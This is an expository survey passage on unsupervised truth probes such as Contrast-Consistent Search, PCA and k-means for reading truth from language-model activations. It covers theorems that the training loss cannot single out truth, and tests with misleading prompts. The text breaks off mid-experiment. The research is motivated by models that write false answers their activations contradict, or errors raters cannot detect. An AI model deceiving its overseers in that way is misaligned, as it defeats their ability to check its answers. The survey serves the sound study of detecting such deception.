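# How prompt wording affects unsupervised truth probes in generative language models

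## How a truth direction is found without labels

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. As it processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, some of which carry information about whether a statement is true. A truth probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to classify the statement as true or false. Most probes learn from examples that people have labeled. An unsupervised truth probe learns without labels, from the model's internal numbers and a few assumptions about the properties of truth, which makes it attractive for questions that nobody can reliably label. The best-known method dates from 2022. Much of the research since then has concerned the problem that its results can depend on how the researcher words the text around the question.

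In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to answer yes-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" from a model's internal activations alone, without using labels or the model's own answers. A model could write a false answer even when its internal activations represent the right one. Training by imitation teaches a model to repeat common misconceptions, and training on human ratings can teach it to write errors that the raters cannot detect. But truth is useful for many tasks, so the same training may also leave a representation of it inside the network.

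Labels are easy to get for questions about cats, but AI systems may one day answer questions that people cannot check. This is one reason to look for a method that doesn't need labels. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), who criticise the method in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, give a subtler reason. Human labels record what people think is true, and nobody has a well-defined procedure for labelling what a model knows.

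### Activations, layers and probes

A model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a vector of numbers, which a stack of layers updates step by step. The vector at a given layer and token is called an activation. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 32-layer model from Meta, each activation has 4,096 numbers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) uses the activation at the last token, as does most work in this area. When a model processes text from left to right, only the last token's activation can contain information from the whole statement.

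A linear probe scores a model's activation without changing the model. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results, and turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score depends on how far along that direction the activation lies. If true statements fall towards one end of the direction and false ones towards the other, researchers call it a truth direction.

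The choice of layer affects how well a probe separates true statements from false ones. Poulis and colleagues trained probes with labels at every layer and found that simple facts about cities became separable in early to middle layers, and arithmetic much later. A probe could also separate one form of sentence well and fail on another. From layer 4 onwards, a probe for sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" was nearly perfect on sentences of that form. But on sentences containing "not", the probes from layers 4 to 10 ranked statements almost exactly backwards, with an AUROC close to 0 (AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one). This problem disappeared in the middle layers.

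### Three kinds of language model

Experiments on truth probes have used three kinds of language model. Encoder-only models, such as RoBERTa and DeBERTa, process a whole passage at once and are trained to fill in masked words. Decoder-only models, such as GPT-J, Chinchilla and Llama, process text from left to right and generate the next token. Encoder-decoder models, such as T5 and UnifiedQA, process the input with one half and generate the output with the other. Decoder-only and encoder-decoder models are called generative because they produce text token by token.

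Where the question and proposed answer go depends on the model's architecture. Burns and colleagues gave encoder-only and decoder-only models the two together. With an encoder-decoder model, a researcher who wants decoder activations can put the question into the encoder and the proposed answer into the decoder. A researcher who wants encoder activations has to put both into the encoder and leave the decoder empty, because otherwise the encoder's input would be the same whichever answer was being tested. Burns and colleagues tried both options and kept the one that generally gave the lower training loss, which was the encoder for T5 and UnifiedQA. Farquhar and colleagues also used encoder activations for their two T5 models, so a fair share of the evidence on generative models comes from the part of the network that doesn't generate text. For the decoder-only Chinchilla-70B, they used layer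 30 of 80.

The method for asking a model directly also depends on the type of model. With a decoder-only model, researchers compare the probabilities of the permitted answers as the next token. *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models* (Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) does the equivalent for an encoder-only model by having it fill a blank from a fixed list of candidates. Burns and colleagues instead further trained RoBERTa and DeBERTa to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and used those judgements as the models' answers.

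### Contrast-Consistent Search

Burns and colleagues proposed Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). It needs no labels because it relies on the fact that the answer to a clear question cannot be both "yes" and "no".

The researcher first writes out each question twice, once with each of two answers that exclude each other, to form a contrast pair. Stoehr and colleagues use the example "Are elephants mammals? Yes" and "Are elephants mammals? No". For film reviews, the answers might be "positive" and "negative". A prompt template supplies the fixed wording around the question. The researcher runs both texts through the model and records an activation for each.

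The two activations in a pair differ in at least two ways: one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true and the other false. Only the difference in truth matters here, but the difference in the last word is usually bigger. CCS therefore subtracts the average activation of the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text's activation, and does the same separately for the "No" texts. Without this step, a probe could satisfy the training objective perfectly by detecting the word "Yes", and it would then answer "yes" to everything. In the first version of the paper, CCS also divided each dimension by its standard deviation, but Burns and colleagues note there that this rescaling is less essential than subtracting the mean. According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), subtracting the mean removes the most salient difference between the halves of the pairs, but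 the next most salient difference may not be knowledge.

Next comes the probe. Write x⁺ for the adjusted activation of the "Yes" text and x⁻ for that of the "No" text. The probe gives each a score

p(x) = σ(θ·x + b),

where θ is the vector of weights, b is a constant, and σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The score is meant to be the probability that the text is true. CCS then adjusts θ and b to make the sum of two penalties, averaged over all pairs, as small as possible:

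consistency loss = (p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)))²

confidence loss = (the smaller of p(x⁺) and p(x⁻))²

The consistency loss is zero when the two scores add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe that scored everything 0.5 would meet this condition, so the confidence loss pushes one of the two scores towards 0.

After training, p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) both estimate the probability that the answer is "yes". The two estimates may differ, so CCS averages them. For example, if p(x⁺) is 0.9 and p(x⁻) is 0.2, the estimates are 0.9 and 0.8, and the "yes" score is 0.85. The consistency loss for this pair is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05.

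| Score of "Yes" text | Score of "No" text | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total | "Yes" score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The original confidence loss has a small flaw in that it favours low scores over high ones. A pair scored 0.1 and 0.1 is as inconsistent as a pair scored 0.9 and 0.9, but its total loss is 0.65 rather than 1.45. Farquhar and colleagues corrected this with a symmetrical version, which later studies have adopted.

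Training takes little compute. Burns and colleagues optimise the weights from ten random starting points and keep the run with the lowest loss. They found that a handful of contrast pairs was often enough to train on.

On Llama-2-7B, the accuracy of CCS seems to come mostly from its confidence loss rather than from the logic in its consistency loss. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) tested each loss separately. On statements about which country a city is in, CCS reached 99% accuracy with both losses, 98% with the confidence loss alone and 70% with the consistency loss alone. On film reviews, the figures were 87%, 81% and 60%. A probe can satisfy the consistency loss by scoring every statement 0.5, but blocking that solution without the confidence loss did not restore accuracy, so the confidence loss must do more than rule it out. Schouten and Bloem's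 explanation is that a probe can only give extreme scores along a direction in which the activations vary a lot. The confidence loss therefore favours high-variance directions, and the contrast between the two answers often lies along one of them.

### PCA and k-means on contrast pairs

PCA on contrast differences looks for variance directly. It subtracts the adjusted activation of each "No" text from that of the matching "Yes" text, then applies principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding the direction along which a set of points is most spread out. Questions that fall on one side of zero along this direction get one answer, and the rest get the other. The method uses no iterative training and no random start. Burns and colleagues also tested it, and its average accuracy was 70.1%, about one point below that of CCS.

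The two methods have more in common than their descriptions suggest. Let a and b be the positions of the two halves of a pair along some direction. Then

Var(a − b) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2 Cov(a, b).

The variance terms are large when the positions are widely spread, which is roughly the condition that lowers the confidence loss. The covariance term adds to the total when the two halves move in opposite ways, which is roughly the consistency condition. Accordingly, Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and PCA agreed more often than two independent methods of equal accuracy would.

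PCA and CCS can differ in accuracy depending on where the activation is read. Schouten and Bloem ended each text with a full stop and read the activation either at the answer word or at the full stop. At the answer word, both methods were 99% accurate on the city statements. At the full stop, CCS was 98% accurate, but PCA dropped to 51%, about chance level, because something other than truth varied most. The direction with the second-greatest variance classified the same statements with 97% accuracy. CCS's accuracy can also depend on its random starting point. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which one sentence may or may not follow from the other, its accuracy at the answer word averaged 71% over 30 random starts, with a standard deviation of 14 points.

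Farquhar and colleagues add k-means, a clustering method. It places two centres among the contrast activations, assigns every point to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. One cluster should then hold the questions whose answer is "yes", and the other should hold those whose answer is "no". In their experiments, k-means and PCA performed similarly.

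### Which end means "true"

None of these methods determines which end of its direction stands for truth. The last two rows of the table above have opposite answers, but both have a loss of zero. The CCS loss therefore can't distinguish a probe that is right about every question from one that is wrong about every question. PCA and k-means have the same problem, since the sign of a principal component is arbitrary and k-means doesn't identify which cluster contains the true statements.

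A probe trained without labels does not identify which side of its direction means "true", so published accuracies rely on labels to decide. Burns and colleagues compute accuracy under both readings and report the higher one, and Farquhar and colleagues do the same in most of their experiments. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) states that only the training is unsupervised. The practice does little harm when a probe is 95% accurate, because a few labelled examples would be enough to choose the right reading. It matters more when accuracy is near 50%, because the reported score cannot fall below 50% and a direction unrelated to truth will usually score slightly above it.

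Burns and colleagues describe a way to tell, without labels, which end of the direction corresponds to true. If the probe puts two statements in opposite clusters, one must be true and the other false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement, and joining them with "or" makes a true one. The cluster where the probe puts the "and" statement is therefore the false one. The logic is sound, but the method works only if the model represents such compound statements correctly and the probe generalizes to them. Burns and colleagues present it as possible in principle and do not use it for their reported accuracies.

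Burns and colleagues also needed labels to balance their datasets so that each answer was correct about half the time. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* argues that the method may therefore not be truly unsupervised, and reports that it can fail when the training set is unbalanced.

### The accuracies reported in 2022

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets covering sentiment, topics, inference, story completion, reading comprehension and common sense, with about nine templates per dataset. They compared CCS with zero-shot accuracy, which is how often the model assigns the higher probability to the correct answer when the prompt contains no worked examples. Models often favour one answer regardless of the question, so the stronger, calibrated baseline shifts the threshold until each answer gets half the predictions. The supervised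 ceiling is the accuracy of a probe trained on the same activations with correct labels.

| Model | Kind | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | PCA on contrast differences | Supervised ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | encoder-only | 64.3% | 62.1% | 65.7% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | encoder-only | 76.3% | 78.5% | 77.0% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | decoder-only | 56.0% | 61.7% | 60.8% | 78.1% |
| T5 | encoder-decoder | 58.8% | 71.5% | 68.3% | 84.6% |
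| UnifiedQA | encoder-decoder | 80.4% | 82.1% | 78.8% | 89.8% |
| Average of the five | | 67.2% | 71.2% | 70.1% | 83.7% |

The average excludes the sixth model, T0, because its training had included nine of the ten datasets. As the last row shows, CCS reached 71.2% without using labels or the model's answers, four points above calibrated zero-shot and 12.5 points below the ceiling. Burns and colleagues also reported that CCS maintained its accuracy on UnifiedQA when a misleading prefix lowered zero-shot accuracy.

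The GPT-J result deserves more attention than the average across models, since almost all of today's leading language models are decoder-only and GPT-J was the only decoder-only model in the study. CCS beat GPT-J's zero-shot answers, but those were barely better than chance, and 61.7% is the lowest CCS accuracy in the table. This is partly due to the model, which also has the lowest accuracy with labels, but mostly due to the search. Labels raise accuracy on the same activations by more than 16 points, so the activations contained the information and CCS did not find the best direction for it.

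Using later models has not been enough to close the gap. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports CCS accuracies of 67% on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), 63% on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and 53% on Alpaca (comparisons between chatbot responses). These are the best results over all layers and both readings of the direction, so if anything they overstate how well CCS works. ICM, the label-free method the paper introduces, scored 77%, 91% and 68% on the same datasets, respectively.

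### Three meanings of prompt dependence

When researchers say that a truth probe "depends on the prompt", they may mean any of three findings. Each finding requires a different experiment, and one can be true without the others.

The most familiar finding is that accuracy changes with the template. Farquhar and colleagues trained probes on Chinchilla under three natural wordings of TruthfulQA questions, and accuracy differed noticeably between them. They fitted a new probe for each wording, whereas Burns and colleagues by default fitted one probe to all the templates of a dataset together, after subtracting each template's average activations. The spread Burns and colleagues report across templates therefore describes how a single direction performs after part of each template's influence has been removed. The subtraction requires a batch of questions in the same template, so it can't be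 applied to a single question in new wording.

The learned direction may also change with the template, whether or not accuracy changes. Poulis and colleagues compared probes for bare statements with probes for the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?". They measured the angle between the two directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for directions at right angles. For simple facts about cities, the two were almost at right angles. These probes were trained with labels, so the lack of supervision cannot be the cause. Each probe can be an excellent classifier under its own template, so measuring accuracy only within each template would not reveal the difference. When a probe trained on one template was applied to the other, accuracy on simple facts fell sharply at some layers. Not every change of wording had this effect, since probes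 for several differently worded instructions had similar directions.

A probe can also change its verdict on the same statement without being retrained, because the surrounding text has changed. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found this in Gemma 3 27B, a decoder-only model from Google, and reported it in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. For questions on the subject of a chat, a direction that separated right answers from wrong ones at the start could rank them the other way round some turns later. They saw similar reversals with CCS.

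A changed verdict of this kind is harder to interpret than a drop in accuracy because the change is sometimes correct. "She is at home" may be true after one paragraph and false after another, and a good probe should reflect that. The change is a problem when the added text has no bearing on the claim. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) reports both effects in the same models. Relevant context moved sentences along the truth direction, as it should, but irrelevant context also moved them by a sizeable amount.

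## Why the training objective cannot single out truth

Burns and colleagues reasoned that few other features of a model share truth's logical structure, so a probe that gave opposite and confident scores to the halves of each contrast pair would probably have found truth. Farquhar and colleagues proved that every yes-or-no property of the questions fits the CCS loss as well as truth does, so the loss can't single out truth. When CCS does find truth, something other than the loss must explain it, such as the model, the optimiser or the prompt.

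### Any property can reach zero loss

Take any rule h that gives each question q a 0 or a 1. The rule could be whether the correct answer is "yes", but it could also be whether the question has an even number of letters, or the result of a coin flip. Now define a probe that scores the "Yes" text as h(q) and the "No" text as 1 − h(q). Its consistency loss is

(h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q))))² = (h(q) − h(q))² = 0.

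The probe's confidence loss is the square of the smaller of h(q) and 1 − h(q). One of these is always 0, so this loss is 0 too. The final "yes" score is the average of h(q) and 1 − (1 − h(q)), which is h(q). The probe therefore has a total loss of 0, and its answers follow the arbitrary rule exactly.

The proof is short because CCS scores each pair separately. Each pair has two scorings with zero loss (1 and 0, or 0 and 1), and the loss doesn't link the choice on one question to the choice on any other. With 100 questions, 2¹⁰⁰ sets of answers have zero loss, and only one of them is correct on every question.

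### Any probe has equally good rivals

A sigmoid never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so no real probe reaches zero loss. Even so, truth does not get a lower loss than every other property. Farquhar and colleagues prove in their second theorem that, for any probe and any target property, another probe has the same loss and predicts the target property instead.

The theorem needs the corrected confidence loss, which is

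(the smallest of p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻))².

If a probe had to give every text the same score k, the original loss would be k² + (2k − 1)², which has a minimum of 0.2 at k = 0.4. Under the corrected loss, k = 0.6 is equally good.

The construction uses a version of "exclusive or" that also works for numbers between 0 and 1:

a ⊕ b = a(1 − b) + b(1 − a).

If b is 0, the result is a. If b is 1, the result is 1 − a. So b works as a switch that either leaves a alone or flips it. Let f(q) be the original probe's verdict on a question, and r(q) the property that the new probe should predict. The new probe is

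p′(x) = p(x) ⊕ (f(q) ⊕ r(q)).

If the old verdict differs from the target, the switch is on and both scores flip, which reverses the verdict except in exact ties at 0.5. Otherwise, the switch is off and both scores stay the same.

Flipping both scores, which replaces each score p with 1 − p, doesn't change the corrected loss. The consistency loss is the square of p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) − 1, and flipping only changes the sign of the quantity being squared. The corrected confidence loss depends on the two scores and their flipped values, and flipping only changes the order of these four numbers. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.2 flip to 0.1 and 0.8. The "yes" score falls from 0.85 to 0.15, but the corrected loss is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 both times. The original loss would fall from 0.05 to 0.02, which is why the theorem needs the correction.

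A low loss is therefore no evidence that a probe has found truth, and neither is a lower loss than some other probe's.

### What the theorems leave open

Both theorems show only that these rival probes exist. Farquhar and colleagues say they haven't proved that a linear probe can express them or that training would find them.

Requiring the probe to be linear restricts it very little when the training set is small. A thousand contrast pairs give 2,000 activations, and each activation of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 4,096 dimensions. With fewer points than dimensions, a linear probe can usually split the points into any two groups, so it can get close to zero loss for almost any set of answers. (Centring rules out the set in which every answer is the same.) Such a probe has memorised its training questions and would be useless on new ones.

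*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) reports signs of such overfitting in practice. On held-out questions, the CCS loss was sometimes higher than 0.2, so a probe that scored every text 0.4 would have done better. The probes often scored both halves of a pair as true, or both as false. Accuracy stayed high because they usually scored the correct half higher than the incorrect one.

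To work on new questions, a probe needs a property that the model represents in a linearly readable way. This requirement rules out coin flips, but truth may not be the only property that meets it. One response in defense of CCS is that only a few truth-like features would remain, so researchers could list them and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and those beliefs can be as consistent under negation as the truth. They expect that stricter logical constraints would exclude trivial distractors but not the beliefs of a simulated character. This part of their argument is a conjecture that the theorems don't establish.

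### A toy model of how the prompt decides

A small invented example shows how a prompt can determine which property wins. It is an illustration and doesn't describe any real network.

Suppose each prompt includes somebody's opinion about the answer. Let s be +1 for the "Yes" text and −1 for the "No" text. Let t be +1 if the correct answer is "yes" and −1 if it is "no", and let o be +1 or −1 according to the stated opinion. The product s·t is then +1 when the text is true, and s·o is +1 when its answer agrees with the opinion. Let the activation be a sum of four terms, each along its own direction at right angles to the others:

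x = a·s·u₁ + c·o·u₂ + g·s·t·u₃ + d·s·o·u₄.

The numbers a, c, g and d are the sizes of the terms. Assume that t and o are independent and that each is +1 half the time. CCS and PCA both centre the "Yes" and "No" activations separately by subtracting each group's average, and PCA then takes the difference within each pair.

| Term | In the "Yes" text | In the "No" text | Difference after centring | Variance |
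|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | a | −a | 0 | 0 |
| Opinion | c·o | c·o | 0 | 0 |
| Truth | g·t | −g·t | 2g·t | 4g² |
| Agreement with the opinion | d·o | −d·o | 2d·o | 4d² |

Centring removes the answer term, which is the same in every "Yes" text, and differencing removes the opinion term, which is the same in both halves of a pair. The truth and agreement terms remain, and the first principal component follows whichever varies more. With g = 1 and d = 2, the truth variance is 4 and the agreement variance is 16, so agreement accounts for 80% of the total. Classifying by this component then gives the opinion on every question, which matches the truth half the time.

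The switch from one property to the other is abrupt. PCA's accuracy on truth falls from 100% at d = 0.9 to 50% at d = 1.1. A slight change of wording could have a large effect if it moved d past g.

CCS behaves similarly but less predictably. The consistency loss can't separate truth from agreement because it is zero along both surviving directions, where the two halves of each pair lie at equal distances on opposite sides of zero. The confidence loss can separate them, but it is lower along the direction with the larger term. With weights of length 1, g = 1 and d = 2, it is about 0.07 along the truth direction and 0.014 along the agreement direction. If the weights can grow without limit, the confidence loss approaches zero along both directions, and the result depends on where training starts and when it stops.

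The opinion term drops out however large c is, so a distractor remains only if it interacts with the answer. The activation has to encode whether the answer at the end of the text matches Alice's view, not just that Alice thinks a film review is positive. This doesn't require the model to represent Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that their results with a stated opinion would look the same if the probe only detected whether the opinion and the answer used the same word, "positive" or "negative".

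### Whether real models have interaction terms

An interaction between an opinion and an answer is plausible, since comparing the two helps a model predict what comes next. An interaction between unrelated features is more surprising. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, thought the idea was wrong and ran experiments to refute it.

Marks took true and false statements about city locations, along with their negations, and put "Alice:" before half of them and "Bob:" before the rest. A probe trained with labels on LLaMA-2-13B could distinguish statements containing exactly one of "Alice:" and "not" from those containing both or neither. The model has no obvious use for this combination. After Marks centred the negated and unnegated statements separately, no linear probe could detect "not", but a probe could still detect the combination. This matches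 the toy model, in which centring removes s but leaves s·o.

The effect may be weaker in some settings. One commenter tried the same test on product reviews with a different model. Probes for the speaker and for the sentiment were each over 90% accurate, but a probe for the combination reached at most 75%. Other commenters suggested that the combinations are a by-product of the model representing one feature slightly differently when another is present, a difference that a probe can pick up.

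If so, most interaction terms should be small, and other results from Marks fit this. A probe trained to recognise true statements from "Alice:" also worked on statements from "Bob:", which would be unlikely if the interaction between speaker and truth were as large as truth itself. So the toy model's components exist in a real network, but d is probably well below g for most unrelated features. Only an unusual prompt or dataset would make d larger than g.

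### When something else varies more than truth

A feature other than truth can dominate a dataset even when nobody has planted a distractor. In COPA, the model has to choose the more plausible cause or effect of an event, such as why a bar closed, and the two options tend to differ in sentiment as well as plausibility. Neither CCS nor PCA does much better than chance on it with Llama-2-7B. To find out why, Schouten and Bloem ranked directions by how strongly the two halves of each contrast pair move in opposite ways. The top direction was 53% accurate, and they found from the examples with the most extreme values that it tracked whether the chosen answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. The second direction predicted the right answer 70% of the time, slightly better than the best of 30 CCS runs.

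*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) reports the same problem in Llama 3.1 8B. Its test used political claims with two unrelated labels, factual accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked about leaning, every method's answers matched leaning better than accuracy. When the prompt asked about accuracy, the answers from CCS, PCA and nearly all the other methods still matched leaning better. The exceptions were ensembles that combined many PCA directions. In the toy model's terms, asking about accuracy did not raise g enough.

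A different objective doesn't necessarily help. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* introduces ICM, a method that searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. The paper tests ICM on pairs of poems where the "better" poem is always the one that mentions the sun, a rule the model isn't told. ICM does no better than guessing. The test is designed to be impossible, and truth is surely more prominent in a model than one person's taste in poems. Still, the result shows that searching for coherent labels doesn't find a concept that isn't already prominent in the model.

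The toy model also assumed that "yes" and "no" are correct equally often. If a share q of the correct answers is "yes", the variance of the truth term falls from 4g² to 4g² × 4q(1 − q), because centring removes part of it along with the answer term. At 90% "yes", 36% of the variance is left, and a balanced distractor has more variance than the truth term if d is above 0.6g. At 100%, none is left. This loss of variance is one explanation for the failures on unbalanced data that *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports.

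But real models don't follow the formula closely. Canavan and colleagues trained probes on solutions to school mathematics problems and varied the share of correct ones. With only correct solutions, CCS and PCA did much worse than with a balanced set, as the formula predicts. With only incorrect solutions, they did as well as with the balanced set or better, although the formula predicts the same drop in both cases. Perhaps the truth term varies in size from one solution to the next. Centring would then remove only its average, and the remaining variation could still reveal the direction.

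### How much the consistency loss contributes

If variance determines what these methods find, the consistency loss in CCS should matter little. Several comparisons suggest this, though none is conclusive.

Scott Emmons pointed out in 2023 that contrast pairs account for most of the performance of CCS. According to Farquhar and colleagues, he drew on Burns and colleagues' own results, in which PCA on contrast differences was roughly 97–98% as accurate as CCS. That ratio slightly overstates how close PCA came, because guessing already scores 50%, but PCA still achieved more than 90% of CCS's improvement over guessing. On Chinchilla, PCA and k-means also performed well, and their results varied less between random starts than those of CCS.

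The high agreement between CCS and PCA also supports this conclusion. Two methods that are each 80% accurate and make independent errors would both be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, so they would agree on 68%. In every case that Farquhar and colleagues tested, the two methods agreed more often than they would have with independent errors. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because some questions are harder for the model than others, and any two reasonable methods will tend to fail on the same ones.

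Farquhar and colleagues also treat PCA as a method that ignores consistency, although maximizing variance favours a form of consistency. The comparisons support the narrower conclusion that once a researcher has built and centred the contrast pairs, the CCS loss adds little to what a standard method would find. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* also supports this conclusion. It introduces a different loss function that, at one setting, produces nearly the same probe weights as CCS and, at a better setting, appears to achieve higher test accuracy than CCS.

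Schouten and Bloem give more direct evidence by training probes on each part of the loss separately and examining their directions. On film reviews, probes trained with only the consistency loss had almost no component along the directions in which the activations vary most. Probes trained with only the confidence loss had an average cosine similarity of over 0.5 with the direction of greatest variance. Low-variance directions satisfy consistency trivially because every score along them is close to 0.5, so any two scores add up to about 1.

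### Many accurate probes

Roger tested whether the direction that CCS finds is the only good one. The experiments used UnifiedQA and GPT-J, on datasets where a probe trained with labels was at least 90% accurate. Roger trained a CCS probe, then a second whose direction had to be orthogonal to the first, then a third orthogonal to both, and so on up to 20 probes. Average accuracy declined only slightly over the series. The decline was smaller on UnifiedQA, where excluding the first direction lowered accuracy from 92% to 91%.

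Even untrained probes with random weights averaged 75% accuracy on some of the easier datasets. Part of this comes from scoring both readings of each probe's direction and keeping the better score. The rest suggests that truth accounts for much of the difference between the two halves of these pairs, so a random direction picks some of it up. A CCS author replied that going from 75% to 95% still cuts the error rate to a fifth, and doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets.

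Roger concluded that there are many truth-like features and that finding the one that corresponds to the model's beliefs might be hard. The same CCS author disagreed, arguing that if true and false texts form two well-separated clusters in a space with thousands of dimensions, many different boundaries will separate them and may all give the same answers. For example, suppose that every true text lies at (1, 1, …, 1) and every false one at (−1, −1, …, −1). Each axis is then a perfect classifier at right angles to all the others, but there is only one feature. Roger also found that removing the single direction that joins the average true text to the average false one reduced the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes to about 50%, which supports this reading.

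It therefore matters whether the probes give different verdicts. On these datasets they can't differ much, because two probes with accuracies of 92% and 91% can disagree on at most 17% of the questions. But people can answer all of these questions, so what they believe about them is almost always true. A probe for truth and a probe for human belief would give nearly the same verdicts here, differing only on questions that people get wrong.

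## Prompts meant to make the model answer wrongly

A model usually answers easy questions correctly, so researchers can't tell from a probe's high accuracy on them whether it tracks the truth or the model's answer. A misleading prompt can make the two differ. The researcher keeps the question the same, adds text that makes the model answer wrongly, and checks whether the probe still gives the right answer. If it does, the probe isn't just repeating the model's output. Burns and colleagues ran the first such test on CCS in 2022.

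### The 2022 prefix

Language models learn to continue text in the style it began in, whether or not the text is correct. Burns and colleagues reasoned that a model should therefore be more likely to answer falsely after a series of false answers. They put the same seven questions, all with absurd answers, in front of every prompt. According to this prefix, Abraham Lincoln was president in 1955 and telescopes work by beams from the eye. Some of the questions, such as the one about the square root of a banana, have no right answer.

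The misleading prefix cut UnifiedQA's calibrated zero-shot accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The prefix affected the other models much less.

| Model | Zero-shot, no prefix | Zero-shot, prefix | CCS, no prefix | CCS, prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 65.6% | 62.1% | 62.2% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 75.5% | 78.5% | 75.4% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 59.2% | 61.7% | 61.2% |
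| T5 | 58.8% | 56.0% | 71.5% | 73.2% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 70.9% | 82.1% | 83.8% |
| T0 | 90.5% | 88.2% | 77.6% | 75.0% |

The prefix lowered zero-shot accuracy by more than three points only for UnifiedQA, and it raised accuracy for two models. A prefix that doesn't mislead a model can't test whether a probe withstands misleading text, so only one of the six models is informative. On DeBERTa, CCS was less robust to the prefix than the model's own answers were, losing 3.1 points of accuracy compared with 0.8.

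Probes other than CCS also did well on UnifiedQA. The accuracy of PCA on contrast differences fell only from 78.8% to 76.7%, and the supervised ceiling stayed at about 90%, so the right answers were still easy to read from the activations.

The experiment's design made the task somewhat easier for CCS. Burns and colleagues report the prefixed results in the same setting as the ordinary ones, which suggests that they trained new probes on the prefixed text. The prefix was also the same for every question, so centring removed its average effect. The experiment therefore tests whether CCS can find a good direction when every text begins with nonsense. Applying a probe trained on ordinary text to misleading text would be a harder test.

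It is also doubtful that UnifiedQA's accuracy fell because the answers in the prefix were false. Burns and colleagues found much the same behaviour when the prefix contained correct answers. They suggest that the prefix may lower accuracy simply because it is unlike the model's usual input.

Burns and colleagues also looked at which tokens UnifiedQA rated most likely after film reviews. Without the prefix, the top two were "positive" and "negative". The prefix made both less likely, and irrelevant tokens took their place. Many of these were numbers, like several of the answers in the prefix. Burns and colleagues take this as some evidence that the model was imitating false text. But a model that had learned to answer wrongly would favour "negative" after a positive review, and its accuracy would fall below 50%. Since UnifiedQA's accuracy was still 70.9% and the new top tokens were irrelevant,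 it seems more likely that the prefix distracted the model.

Burns and colleagues also made a model's output uninformative in another way. They took a DeBERTa model trained only to fill in masked words and put the proposed answer in the middle of the prompt, before the review it described. On Amazon product reviews, CCS reached 93.7% accuracy, against 71.6% for a zero-shot method adapted to this prompt format. This is good evidence that CCS can do more than recover the model's output. However, the output was uninformative rather than wrong, and DeBERTa is an encoder-only model, not a generative one.

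### Encoder and decoder

The UnifiedQA result in the table comes from the encoder. When Burns and colleagues trained CCS on the decoder, which generates the answer, the prefix lowered CCS's accuracy by 7.5 points, from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as much as the 9.5-point drop in the accuracy of the model's own answers. They conclude that the middle of the network is more robust than the end and less closely tied to the output.

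The difference may also arise because the encoder probe and the zero-shot answer come from separate runs of the model on different inputs. The proposed answer must be in the encoder for an encoder probe, whereas for a decoder probe it is in the decoder, where UnifiedQA also generates its own answers.

The comparison between encoder and decoder therefore changes both the part of the network and the layout of the input, and it can't show which of them matters. The encoder receives the prefix in both cases, so a missing prefix can't explain its robustness. The decoder result is more relevant to detecting false answers, because it comes from conditions closer to those in which the model gives its wrong answers.

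### Stronger prompts in 2023

In 2023 a follow-up experiment used texts that misled more of the models. It covered the same datasets and five of the six models from 2022, leaving out T0. The researchers tried four additions to the prompt.

| Added text | Position | Models whose zero-shot accuracy it affected |
|---|---|---|
| "What is the incorrect answer?" | after the prompt | all but T5 |
| "What is the incorrect answer?" | before the prompt | UnifiedQA and T5 |
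| "One of the following choices is", then the wrong answer | before the prompt | all |
| "One of the following choices is", then the right answer | before the prompt | all |

(The last column leaves out GPT-J, for reasons given below.)

This time the researchers trained each probe on clean prompts and tested it on altered ones. They did the same with probes trained on correct labels, and used the average of 100 random probes as a baseline. They always scored answers against the original question, even when the added text asked for the wrong answer.

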